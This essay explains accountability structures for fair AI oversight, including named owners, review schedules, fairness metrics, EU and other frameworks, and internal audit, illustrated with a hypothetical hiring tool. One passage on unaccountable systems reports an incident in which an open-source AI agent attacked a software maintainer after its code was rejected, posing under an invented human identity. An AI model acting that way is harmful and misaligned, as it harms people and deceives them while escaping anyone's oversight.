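# Accountability and regular review in AI governance: how oversight of fairness is kept consistent

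## Fairness principles, accountability and what governance frameworks ask for

AI governance is the rules, roles and procedures that organisations and governments use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many companies and public agencies have adopted a fairness principle, a general commitment that a system should not unjustly treat groups of people differently. Often the commitment exists only as a policy statement, which is a published principle, code or promise with no owner, schedule or consequence. An accountability structure adds the roles, committees, reviews and consequences through which an organisation makes people answer for a goal. Much of the strongest evidence on how much such structures achieve beyond a policy statement comes from employment and pay, outside AI.

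A hypothetical retailer buys software that scores each job applicant's CV and forwards the best-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The retailer promises in its published principles that its AI treats every applicant fairly. A year after launch, a recruiter has the impression that older applicants rarely get through.

The promise applies to this case but leaves almost everything about what happens next undecided. It is unclear who should check the tool, because the vendor trained the model, the recruitment team chose the cut-off score, and the IT department runs the software. "Fairly" could mean that older and younger applicants get through at the same rate, or that the tool makes mistakes about them equally often, and the same tool can meet one standard and fail the other. There is no deadline for checking. If someone finds a gap, the principle allows the retailer to repair the tool, switch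 it off or file the finding away.

### Accountability

When a company calls itself accountable, it often means little more than that it behaves well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word, used this loosely, to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, not AI systems, but his definition allows the actor to be a person or an organisation and the forum to be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It therefore also fits a head of recruitment who answers to a review committee.

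Companies offer transparency, participation and control as accountability, but each falls short of it. Putting the tool's pass rates by age on a page that all the retailer's staff can open is transparency. Bovens treats this as a precondition for accountability because a forum needs information, but publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. A workshop with job-seekers before launch is participation, which informs a decision in advance but does not require anyone to justify or judge it afterwards. A technical lock that stops engineers from releasing a model without test results is control, which directs what people do without anyone having to explain themselves. All three can be worth having, but the retailer could have them all without anyone being answerable for how the tool treats older applicants.

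Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. A committee that could penalise someone therefore qualifies even if it never has. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums reward good conduct and because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish, still obtain redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. A company review board with no power to stop a hiring tool can therefore be part of an accountability relation if an executive who has that power receives its findings, though the strength of the arrangement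 then depends on that executive's willingness to act.

People are held accountable for what they have already done, but expecting a hostile judgement can lead them to change their conduct before it arrives. This is the main reason to think a review could make a tool fairer before the reviewers have found anything.

Large organisations pose a further difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision, some leave before its results appear, and what the organisation does becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last approach by far the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to work out who did what. For the hiring tool, that means separating the effects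 of the vendor's model from those of the recruiters' cut-off. Some organisations try to settle that question before anything goes wrong by appointing a named owner, who answers for a particular system's fairness results.

### Consistency

Consistent oversight means that similar cases get similar scrutiny across systems, reviewers and time. An organisation can hold people to account without achieving this. The retailer might review its hiring tool thoroughly but let the software that allocates weekend shifts go live on one manager's signature. Two reviewers might disagree about the same test results. A reviewer might accept a gap in March that they rejected in January.

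*Govern*, part of the risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that without written policies, risk management can become subjective across an organisation and make risks worse over time. It suggests that staff estimate the severity and likelihood of a system's possible impact, combine the two into a score (risk ≈ impact × likelihood), and place every system in the organisation on the same scale, which can be as simple as red, amber and green. The hiring tool and the shift tool would then get the same depth of review if they had the same score. This works only for systems that someone has listed, so NIST also recommends an inventory of all AI systems in use and cautions that a partial inventory may not provide the value of a full one.

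Consistent reviews can still be wrong. If the retailer tests all its tools in the same way every year, but only compares men with women, every review will miss any unfair treatment of older applicants. Agreement between reviewers therefore doesn't show that they are right. But if two reviewers reach opposite conclusions from the same file, at least one of them is wrong, and an organisation can learn this without knowing the right answer.

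### Why fairness measures conflict

The simplest measure of fairness is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. If a screening tool forwards 50 of 100 younger applicants and 20 of 100 older ones, the selection rates are 50% and 20%. Reviewers often summarise this comparison in a single figure, the impact ratio. Selection rates matter in US law because of the doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns policies that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group.

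Other measures compare error rates. A hiring tool can reject someone who would have done the job well, or forward someone who would not. These measures show whether the tool makes each mistake equally often for both groups.

The two approaches conflict whenever the groups differ in the quality the tool is meant to predict. Suppose 50 of the 100 younger applicants could do the job but only 20 of the 100 older ones could, perhaps because the advertisement attracted many older people from unrelated trades. A tool that made no errors would forward only those 70 people. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, but it would select 50% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones. To equalise selection rates while still forwarding 70 people, the retailer would have to take 35 from each group. It would then reject at least 15 capable younger applicants and forward at least 15 older ones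 who could not do the job.

Because real tools make mistakes, a third measure also matters, the share of forwarded applicants who are capable. For example, the tool might forward 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest in both age groups.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Capable of the job | 50 | 20 |
| Capable and forwarded | 40 | 16 |
| Not capable but forwarded | 10 | 16 |
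| All forwarded | 50 | 32 |
| Capable share of those forwarded | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are the same for both groups, but half of the older candidates who reach an interview will disappoint the recruiter, compared with a fifth of the younger ones. The recruiter may well draw the wrong conclusion about older people in general. The problem extends beyond this example. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no risk score can be equally reliable for two groups and also balanced in its errors about them, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate.

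The example also makes the unrealistic assumption that someone knows which applicants were capable. The retailer never finds out whether most of the people it rejects could have done the job. For those it hires, it has supervisors' ratings, which may themselves be biased. The law can add another constraint. NIST notes that some techniques that use demographic information to reduce a disparity may conflict with the prohibition on intentional discrimination.

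Somebody has to choose a fairness measure, and a reviewer who chooses it after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the tool passes.

### Four frameworks and their legal force

Governments and standards bodies have set out what an organisation should have in place. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising version 1.0. Govern, one of the framework's four functions, covers policies and responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which applies ordinary business roles, audits and management meetings to AI. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

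The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, so it would not apply to a private retailer.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Canada's directive |
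|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, certifiable | Binding | Binding on federal departments |
| From | January 2023 | December 2023 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | April 2019, with compliance from April 2020 |
| Owners | Clear roles and responsibilities | Roles and authority from top management | Accountability framework for management and staff | Assistant deputy minister or another named official |
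| Reviews | Periodic, at a frequency the organisation sets | Internal audit and management review at planned intervals | Regular systematic review, monitoring after release | Bias testing before launch, scheduled monitoring afterwards |
| Records | Inventory, standard documentation | Evidence of audits and reviews | Technical documentation, logs for at least six months | Published impact assessment |
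| Correction | Incident response, appeal and override | Corrective action and a check that it worked | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | Recourse for people who contest a decision |

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that start to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

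One of those standards, EN 18286, covers these internal arrangements. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a practical basis for defining responsibilities and documenting processes under the Act. The law firm CMS writes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that, once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that complies with it will have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries no such presumption. It attests that an organisation runs a management system of the required kind, and an organisation can hold one even if one of its hiring tools treats older applicants badly.

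### Who has to answer

The Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Under Article 17, in the European Commission's current edition of the text, a provider must run a documented quality management system that includes an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every part of it. Because these responsibilities can be assigned by function, a vendor can satisfy the wording with one person in charge of data, another of testing and a third of incident reports, with none of them responsible for whether the hiring tool is fair.

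As a deployer, the retailer must follow Article 26 and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the hardest of these requirements to meet, though it is easy to assume that it has been met. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams in practice point to an organisational chart and consider that sufficient.

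NIST recommends that organisations identify who evaluates whether their risk processes work and who corrects them when they do not. It also suggests that people put their contact details on the documents they produce, which may increase their sense of ownership. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to top management to assign responsibility and authority. Canada's directive comes closest to naming an owner, because it makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses a system responsible for that system, unless the head of the department names someone else.

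### How often, and against what

All four frameworks call for scheduled review, whether or not anyone has reported a problem, but none specifies how often. NIST tells organisations to determine the frequency themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for review at planned intervals. Article 9 of the AI Act describes risk management as a continuous process requiring "regular systematic review and updating", and Article 17 requires the provider to document how often it will carry out its tests. Canada's directive requires scheduled monitoring but leaves the timing to the department.

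There is a good argument for not fixing a review interval, since a tool that its vendor retrains every week needs more attention than one that has not changed since launch. But this makes oversight less consistent. One vendor can plan a review every quarter while another with a near-identical hiring tool plans one every three years, and both will have a planned interval. Some rules do set a minimum frequency or a fixed interval. Australia's policy on AI in government, in effect since September 2024, requires agencies to update a public statement about their AI use at least once a year, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools.

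The frameworks also provide for triggered review, which is reassessment after an event such as a new model version or a complaint. The Canadian official must update the impact assessment when a system's function or scope changes. The EU Act requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, and deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Telling people matters for triggered review because applicants who don't know that software scored their CVs are unlikely to complain about it.

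The AI Act is stricter than the other frameworks about when providers choose a measure, but it does not specify which one. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand, which prevents them from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. A provider could still pick selection rates or error rates and set a generous threshold. Article 10 requires an examination of the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, but it also sets no numerical limit.

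Checking for bias requires data about the groups concerned, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. The Omnibus therefore added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Union stated expressly that the article does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

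### Records, correction and consequences

A review after release depends on the records people kept. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. According to Recital 155, which explains the requirement, the purpose is to learn from experience and take corrective action in time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the duties apply to hiring tools.

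Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that keeps them for only six months and reviews its hiring tool once a year will have lost half of the year's logs by the time of the review. The Act does not prevent this, so whoever sets the review schedule has to set the retention period to match.

The EU AI Act is the clearest about what must follow a bad result. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. But the Act sets no numerical limit for fairness, so a vendor that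 finds a gap between older and younger applicants first has to decide whether the gap counts as non-conformity. That decision will depend heavily on the thresholds the vendor set for itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a fuller internal process, in which an organization corrects the fault, finds and removes its cause, and later checks that the remedy worked. NIST suggests incident response plans and an "appeal and override" process that lets a person reconsider the system's decision.

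Under Bovens's definition, the frameworks differ widely on consequences. An organisation that ignores NIST's advice faces no forum except one it has created. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the forum is the certifying auditor and the consequence is loss of the certificate, but this applies only to organisations that chose to seek one. The Canadian official answers within government, where the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can impose measures on a department. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand documents and impose fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. This oversight comes late for hiring tools, because the vendor of a CV-scoring tool judges its own conformity before release. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems.

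There may never be a forum for tools already in use. If the first unit of a hiring tool lawfully reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the vendor may keep selling copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those for private employers have no such deadline. This exemption gives vendors some reason to leave a design unchanged, even where a redesign would narrow the gap between older and younger applicants.

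## Named owners and the authority they need

Organisations often feel ready for AI before they have decided who is accountable for it. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which 77% of organisations believed they could design and build AI responsibly, while just a quarter had set up clear roles for AI responsibility. A named owner of the retailer's hiring tool would have to explain why few older applicants get through and what the retailer is doing about it.

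### Assigning an owner

The first step is an inventory of AI systems. Spink and Davis recommend a single register that every AI project must enter. The retailer's entry for the hiring tool would record the vendor, the version in use, the decisions the tool affects and the owner's name.

The retailer then chooses one person. A good candidate is someone who already decides whether and how the business uses the tool, perhaps the product manager for recruitment software. A data analyst may understand the scores better but cannot change the cut-off or cancel the contract. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, recommends allocating accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident. By then, everyone involved has a reason to understate their own part.

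The owner does not have to do all the work. Many companies separate the roles in a responsibility assignment matrix. The version in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) crosses the groups involved in an AI system with the stages of its life, and each cell gives a group's level of involvement at that stage. A simple one for the hiring tool might look like this, with the product manager answering for every row:

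| Task | Does the work | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Procurement | Legal, recruiters |
| Setting the cut-off score | Recruitment team | Data analyst |
| Testing results by age | Data analyst | Legal, vendor |
| Switching the tool off | IT department | Head of recruitment |

The analyst answers to the product manager for running the test properly, and the manager answers for what happens afterwards. Advisers do not approve anything. Writing these roles down helps because colleagues may otherwise believe, a year later, that a lawyer who only read a test report had approved it.

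The register goes out of date on the day an owner changes jobs, so the retailer also needs a handover record. This should list the unresolved findings, the corrections the outgoing owner promised and their deadlines, the fairness measure and threshold in use, and the retailer's contractual rights against the vendor. The outgoing and incoming owners both sign it. If there is no successor yet, ownership passes to the departing owner's manager, which gives the manager a reason to find one.

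### What an owner has to control

An employer changes very little just by writing an owner's name in a register. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only through an institution's rules. Likewise, the hiring tool's owner needs powers that the retailer has granted and other departments recognise.

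The named owner needs access to the hiring tool's scores, the recruiters' decisions and the applicants' ages, and permission to link them. At many employers, those records sit in different systems under different managers, any of whom can delay a fairness test by declining to share them.

A named owner also needs money and working time. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, quote a worker who asked whether teams had funds to replace or relabel a faulty dataset, or even the staff to carry out a fairness evaluation. If an owner has to borrow an analyst from another team, her test has to wait until that team can spare one.

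Finally, she must be able to delay a release, change how the business uses the tool, or stop using it. At a workshop that Rakova, Yang and colleagues ran at a machine-learning conference, several groups called for a veto over AI systems that no other consideration could override (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Few companies are likely to give a product manager that much power. A weaker arrangement lets an executive overrule the owner, but only in writing and with reasons. The executive then has to answer for the decision.

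### When the vendor holds the data

Suppose the product manager becomes the hiring tool's owner a year after launch. She asks the vendor how it tested the tool on older applicants and gets a one-page statement that the tool passed an internal bias test. The vendor will not release the test data, citing trade secrets and the privacy of other customers, and the contract gives her no right to them.

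She can still examine what the tool does at the retailer. Of last year's applicants who gave their age, 800 were under 40 and 400 were 40 or over. The tool forwarded 240 of the younger group (30%) and 72 of the older group (18%). Because the retailer kept the scores, an analyst can also work out the effect of a lower cut-off. One possible value would have let through 360 younger applicants (45%) and 164 older ones (41%), so much of the gap comes from older people who score just below the current cut-off. She has the power to change it, though this lower value would have given recruiters 212 more CVs to read.

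She cannot find out why older applicants score lower. Their CVs may fit these jobs less well, or the model may penalise long careers and old qualifications. She also cannot tell whether the vendor tested the model on enough older people for the result to be reliable, or whether the vendor's next update will undo her correction.

The vendor may be stuck too. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) point out in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that a company that wants to audit its AI system for bias may need sensitive data that another organisation holds. Here the vendor has the model and the retailer has the applicants' ages, so neither can complete the test alone.

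The manager can therefore answer for the retailer's decision to use the tool, for the cut-off, and for what recruiters do with the scores, but not for the model's design. She should record in the register that the model's fairness is unknown. She can then restrict the tool to sorting CVs that a recruiter will read anyway, suspend it, or ask an executive to threaten to end the vendor's contract.

All of this would have been easier before the retailer signed the contract. An owner appointed before the purchase could have asked for terms that provided test results by age group, notice of new versions, a right to independent testing, and a right to suspend the tool without penalty.

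Other buyers describe a similar dependence. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had built AI into core business processes. Ten said they had to place "blind faith" in third parties' compliance, and participants felt that even a site visit would not let them fully trust a supplier's governance. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

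### What responsible-AI staff have reported

Companies gave few of their first AI ethics staff the authority an owner needs. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone on their initiatives, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. One said that raising fairness concerns led to the question "Whose job is this?" Several felt that colleagues listened to them because they were senior, so a junior analyst who finds a problem might not be heard.

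Ali and colleagues found much the same difficulty in a more established profession. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and resources, and many resisted recommendations likely to delay a launch. Ethics staff could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion. They put their effort into receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the scrutiny a product received depended partly on who was building it. One director outside the ethics teams said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that fairness issues rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

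Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed to talk may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Still, interviewees in both sets of interviews gave closely matching accounts of the lack of authority.

More recent research shows companies formalising these jobs. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated positions and established testing procedures, and in some companies good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. But responsible-AI teams are still understaffed, some of the roles have little job security, and more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave the work low priority.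 Deng and colleagues recommend making people explicitly responsible for outcomes and giving them the authority to make decisions and a way to escalate concerns. The evidence supports this only indirectly, because interviews were the main method and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. While the studies describe in detail how staff experience these roles, they provide very little evidence on whether naming an owner makes a system fairer.

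Responsibility also remains unclear outside the specialist teams. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Some described departments that regarded AI compliance as a distraction and thought another department should handle it. Participants disagreed about whether an AI system's provider was accountable for all of it, including parts and data from elsewhere.

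Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that in some settings nobody can be accountable. They drew on earlier literature and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals to compile 20 conditions that produce this result, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. A retailer with a hiring tool is better placed because it can always name whoever decided to use the tool.

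### Senior managers in finance

British financial regulation has a longer record of holding named individuals accountable, though for misconduct and financial risk rather than the fairness of AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It wanted individuals to answer for decisions because it believed that otherwise no one would.

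The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and every firm keeps a map of how its management responsibilities fit together. Firms must assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, to a particular senior manager. Each senior manager must take reasonable steps in carrying out their responsibilities.

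The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, assessed the results after four years in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It surveyed firms, senior managers and its own supervisors, and conducted interviews. Of the senior managers who took part, 94% reported positive changes in behaviour. Supervisors used the regime to clarify who was responsible for new business risks. Firms were adjusting executives' pay after things went wrong, but the PRA was unsure whether the regime had made those adjustments larger or more frequent.

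These answers are encouraging, but they came from people describing their own profession to their regulator, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Reid also notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of about 1,500 institutions.

Formal action was rare. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, a law firm's summary of the evaluation, reports 16 rule-breach notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, against roughly 7,850 approved positions. Over a similar period, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. These totals are not enough to tell whether managers behaved better because they knew they could be punished, firms failed to report breaches,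 or regulators failed to pursue them.

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. Much of the criticism concerned the rule that firms must certify staff below the senior managers as fit for their jobs every year. Several respondents called the certificate a formality. Some also warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave important risks without an owner. The regulators have already relaxed some of their own rules, including those on statements of responsibilities, and most of the changes in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) took effect on 24 April.

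The most useful difference for AI is that a bank's finance director already had power when the regime attached a personal duty to the job, while ethics staff at technology companies were given the duty first and then had to seek the power. The PRA prefers to assign new risks to existing senior roles where possible, and an employer could do the same with fairness. The employer would still lack an outside regulator to check whether the person had taken reasonable steps.

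### How ownership fails

The problem of many hands can also arise within oversight itself, when an organisation adds people until none of them is in charge. In the lending example in Frimpong's *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), technology teams run the AI system's infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability, a data team oversees the datasets, and operational managers act on the results. Everyone can do their own part competently while the lender turns down creditworthy people from one group. Frimpong argues that regulation can make this worse by prompting companies to add more layers of oversight, but the paper is theoretical and does not test the claim. A company can check whether it has this problem by asking each department who can switch the system off.

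A single owner with formal powers may still be reluctant to use them. Ali and colleagues report that technology companies tended to judge employees on product metrics, so a manager who delayed a launch to investigate a fairness problem could damage her prospects. Financial rewards can also distort the checks. Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that bonuses often depended on objectives such as compliance certification, which gave staff a reason to pass their own systems. Spink and Davis advise that the team delivering a system should not be its only approver, and the same caution applies to an owner whose bonus depends on the launch.

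An owner without real power is also a convenient person to blame. Nguyen and colleagues list scapegoating as a recognised barrier to accountability. One worker told Ali and colleagues that he had started the AI ethics work at a company but left because he would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with no protection, if a problem appeared around a launch. The reasonable-steps duty in finance suggests a fairer standard, under which the employer judges an owner on what she knew, what she asked for and what she did. A dated record is valuable under this standard. If it shows that the product manager requested money for an age test in March and her director refused, the director should have to explain the missing test.

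Reorganisations can remove an owner without anyone deciding to do so. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. Reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. A company can reduce the damage by attaching ownership to a post as well as a person, and by checking the register for posts that no longer exist whenever it merges or abolishes teams.

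### Shared ownership

Some practitioners would prefer to spread accountability across teams, and the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named this among the arrangements that helped their work. The idea appeals because no single person at the retailer is likely to understand the vendor's model, the cut-off and the job advertisement equally well. Naming one owner can also lead everyone else to stop thinking about fairness. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams treated fairness as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even when they had the necessary expertise themselves.

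But people can share the work while one person remains accountable for the result. When several actors contribute to one outcome, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* recommends making their shared responsibilities explicit to avoid an "accountability vacuum". At the retailer, the recruitment team could answer to the product manager for the cut-off and the analyst could answer to her for the tests, while she answers for the overall result. Finance combines individual and shared responsibility in a similar way, and most of the people the PRA consulted considered individual accountability compatible with a board's collective responsibility.

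This arrangement works only if the owner can direct the people who contribute. The product manager can direct the vendor only as far as the contract allows. If she also cannot overrule the head of recruitment on the cut-off, she is too junior to be the owner, and the retailer should name someone more senior.

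## Review boards, independent challenge and internal audit

A named owner judges her own work unless someone else can question it. Many organisations split that checking among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The team that runs a system manages its risks from day to day. A risk or compliance function advises that team and challenges its decisions. Internal audit checks that both have done their work, and reports to the company's directors instead of its managers.

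The three lines of defence model comes from outside AI. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says its popularity rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, when banking regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The big technology companies did not appear to have adopted it when Schuett wrote.

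### The hiring tool under three checks

Suppose the retailer's product manager wants to lower the hiring tool's cut-off. Her analyst found that the new value would have nearly closed the age gap among last year's applicants (45% against 41%). She writes up the change, the evidence and the extra reading it will create, and sends the file to compliance.

The compliance officer, who does not report to anyone in recruitment, notices that the analyst tested the cut-off on the same applicants used to choose it. A value that suits last year's scores may do less well on new ones, so he asks for a second test on the latest quarter. In that quarter, the lower cut-off would let through 97 of 220 younger applicants (44%) and 37 of 110 older ones (34%). The gap is wider than in the first test, but some of it could be chance because the numbers are small. He accepts the new cut-off on the condition that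 recruiters must also read the CVs that fall below it until the vendor explains the older applicants' lower scores.

Six months later, an internal auditor opens the file. She checks that the age test took place, that compliance saw all the results, and that recruiters are following the condition, but she does not repeat the test. The software's access log shows that recruiters in two of the retailer's five offices have never opened a CV below the cut-off. Compliance had marked the condition as met because the head of recruitment had confirmed it by email. The auditor reports both failures to the directors' audit committee.

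Each of these checks can fail, and Schuett lists weaknesses that critics found in banks and other firms. Managers who take risks often earn more by pursuing profit than by reducing risk. The people who challenge them may be too close to them, lack the expertise to argue, or fail to realise that they see only what the operating team chooses to show. Internal audit depends on the knowledge of individual auditors. Several layers of oversight can also make everyone feel safer than they are.

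Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, researchers compared business units within the same company and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Because this finding concerns perceived business risk, it provides little evidence about how fairly job applicants are treated.

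### Effective challenge in banks

US bank regulators call what the compliance officer did "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

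Effective criticism, by this definition, requires expertise, independence and influence, but people often have only two of the three. A data scientist at the vendor of a hiring tool understands the tool but wants to sell it. A compliance officer may be independent but lack the expertise to notice that an analyst has tested a cut-off on the same data used to choose it. Many of the early AI ethics staff at technology companies had the expertise but no authority to require changes. The definition is useful because it counts a criticism as effective only if the critic can get something changed.

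On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued SR 26-2, model risk guidance that replaces the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The guidance is expressly non-binding. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, but regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change, also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

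Two features limit what an organisation concerned with fairness can borrow. "Model risk" here means the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a lending model that predicts defaults well but unfairly turns away one group could pass validation if the bank does not expect the unfairness to cost it money. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. That is reasonable for a small bank with few specialists, but it also allows a bank to place reviewers alongside developers, a weakness Schuett lists.

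### Raji and colleagues' internal audit

Even a well-placed expert can challenge only what the evidence reveals. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early and detailed method for gathering that evidence inside a company before launch. The auditors are employees, so they can examine training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see. The paper describes the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It illustrates the method with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

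The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditors read the product's requirements, establish which of the company's principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. An error by the booth would probably only annoy people, but an error by the screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family.

The next stage is mapping, in which the auditors record who built each part of the system, interview those people, and start a list of the ways the system could fail. The list follows a method from aerospace engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. At this stage the booth looks less harmless, because it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

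In the artifact collection stage, the auditors check that the product team has produced the necessary documents. These include a model card, which describes a model's purpose and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the data behind it. The booth's datasheet shows a fairly even split between women and men, but 77.8% of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write it, or they may write it themselves.

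During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They show the booth confusing faces and run a range of family profiles through the screening tool to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from and agree with the engineers on a plan of repairs. The consultancy might retrain the booth's model on more varied photographs, leave the smile trigger off by default, and go ahead with the booth. It might suspend or cancel the screening tool. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

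Both cases are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't test whether it catches more problems than ordinary quality checks. Raji and colleagues also don't say how a company should choose which systems to audit, or how close to parity is acceptable.

Their "internal audit" differs from internal audit in the three lines model. Their auditors test the product and help plan the repairs, whereas the retailer's internal auditor checks whether other people did so. If she had helped write the plan, she would later be assessing her own advice. A company that adopts the method should therefore assign the work to compliance or a specialist testing team, without involving internal audit.

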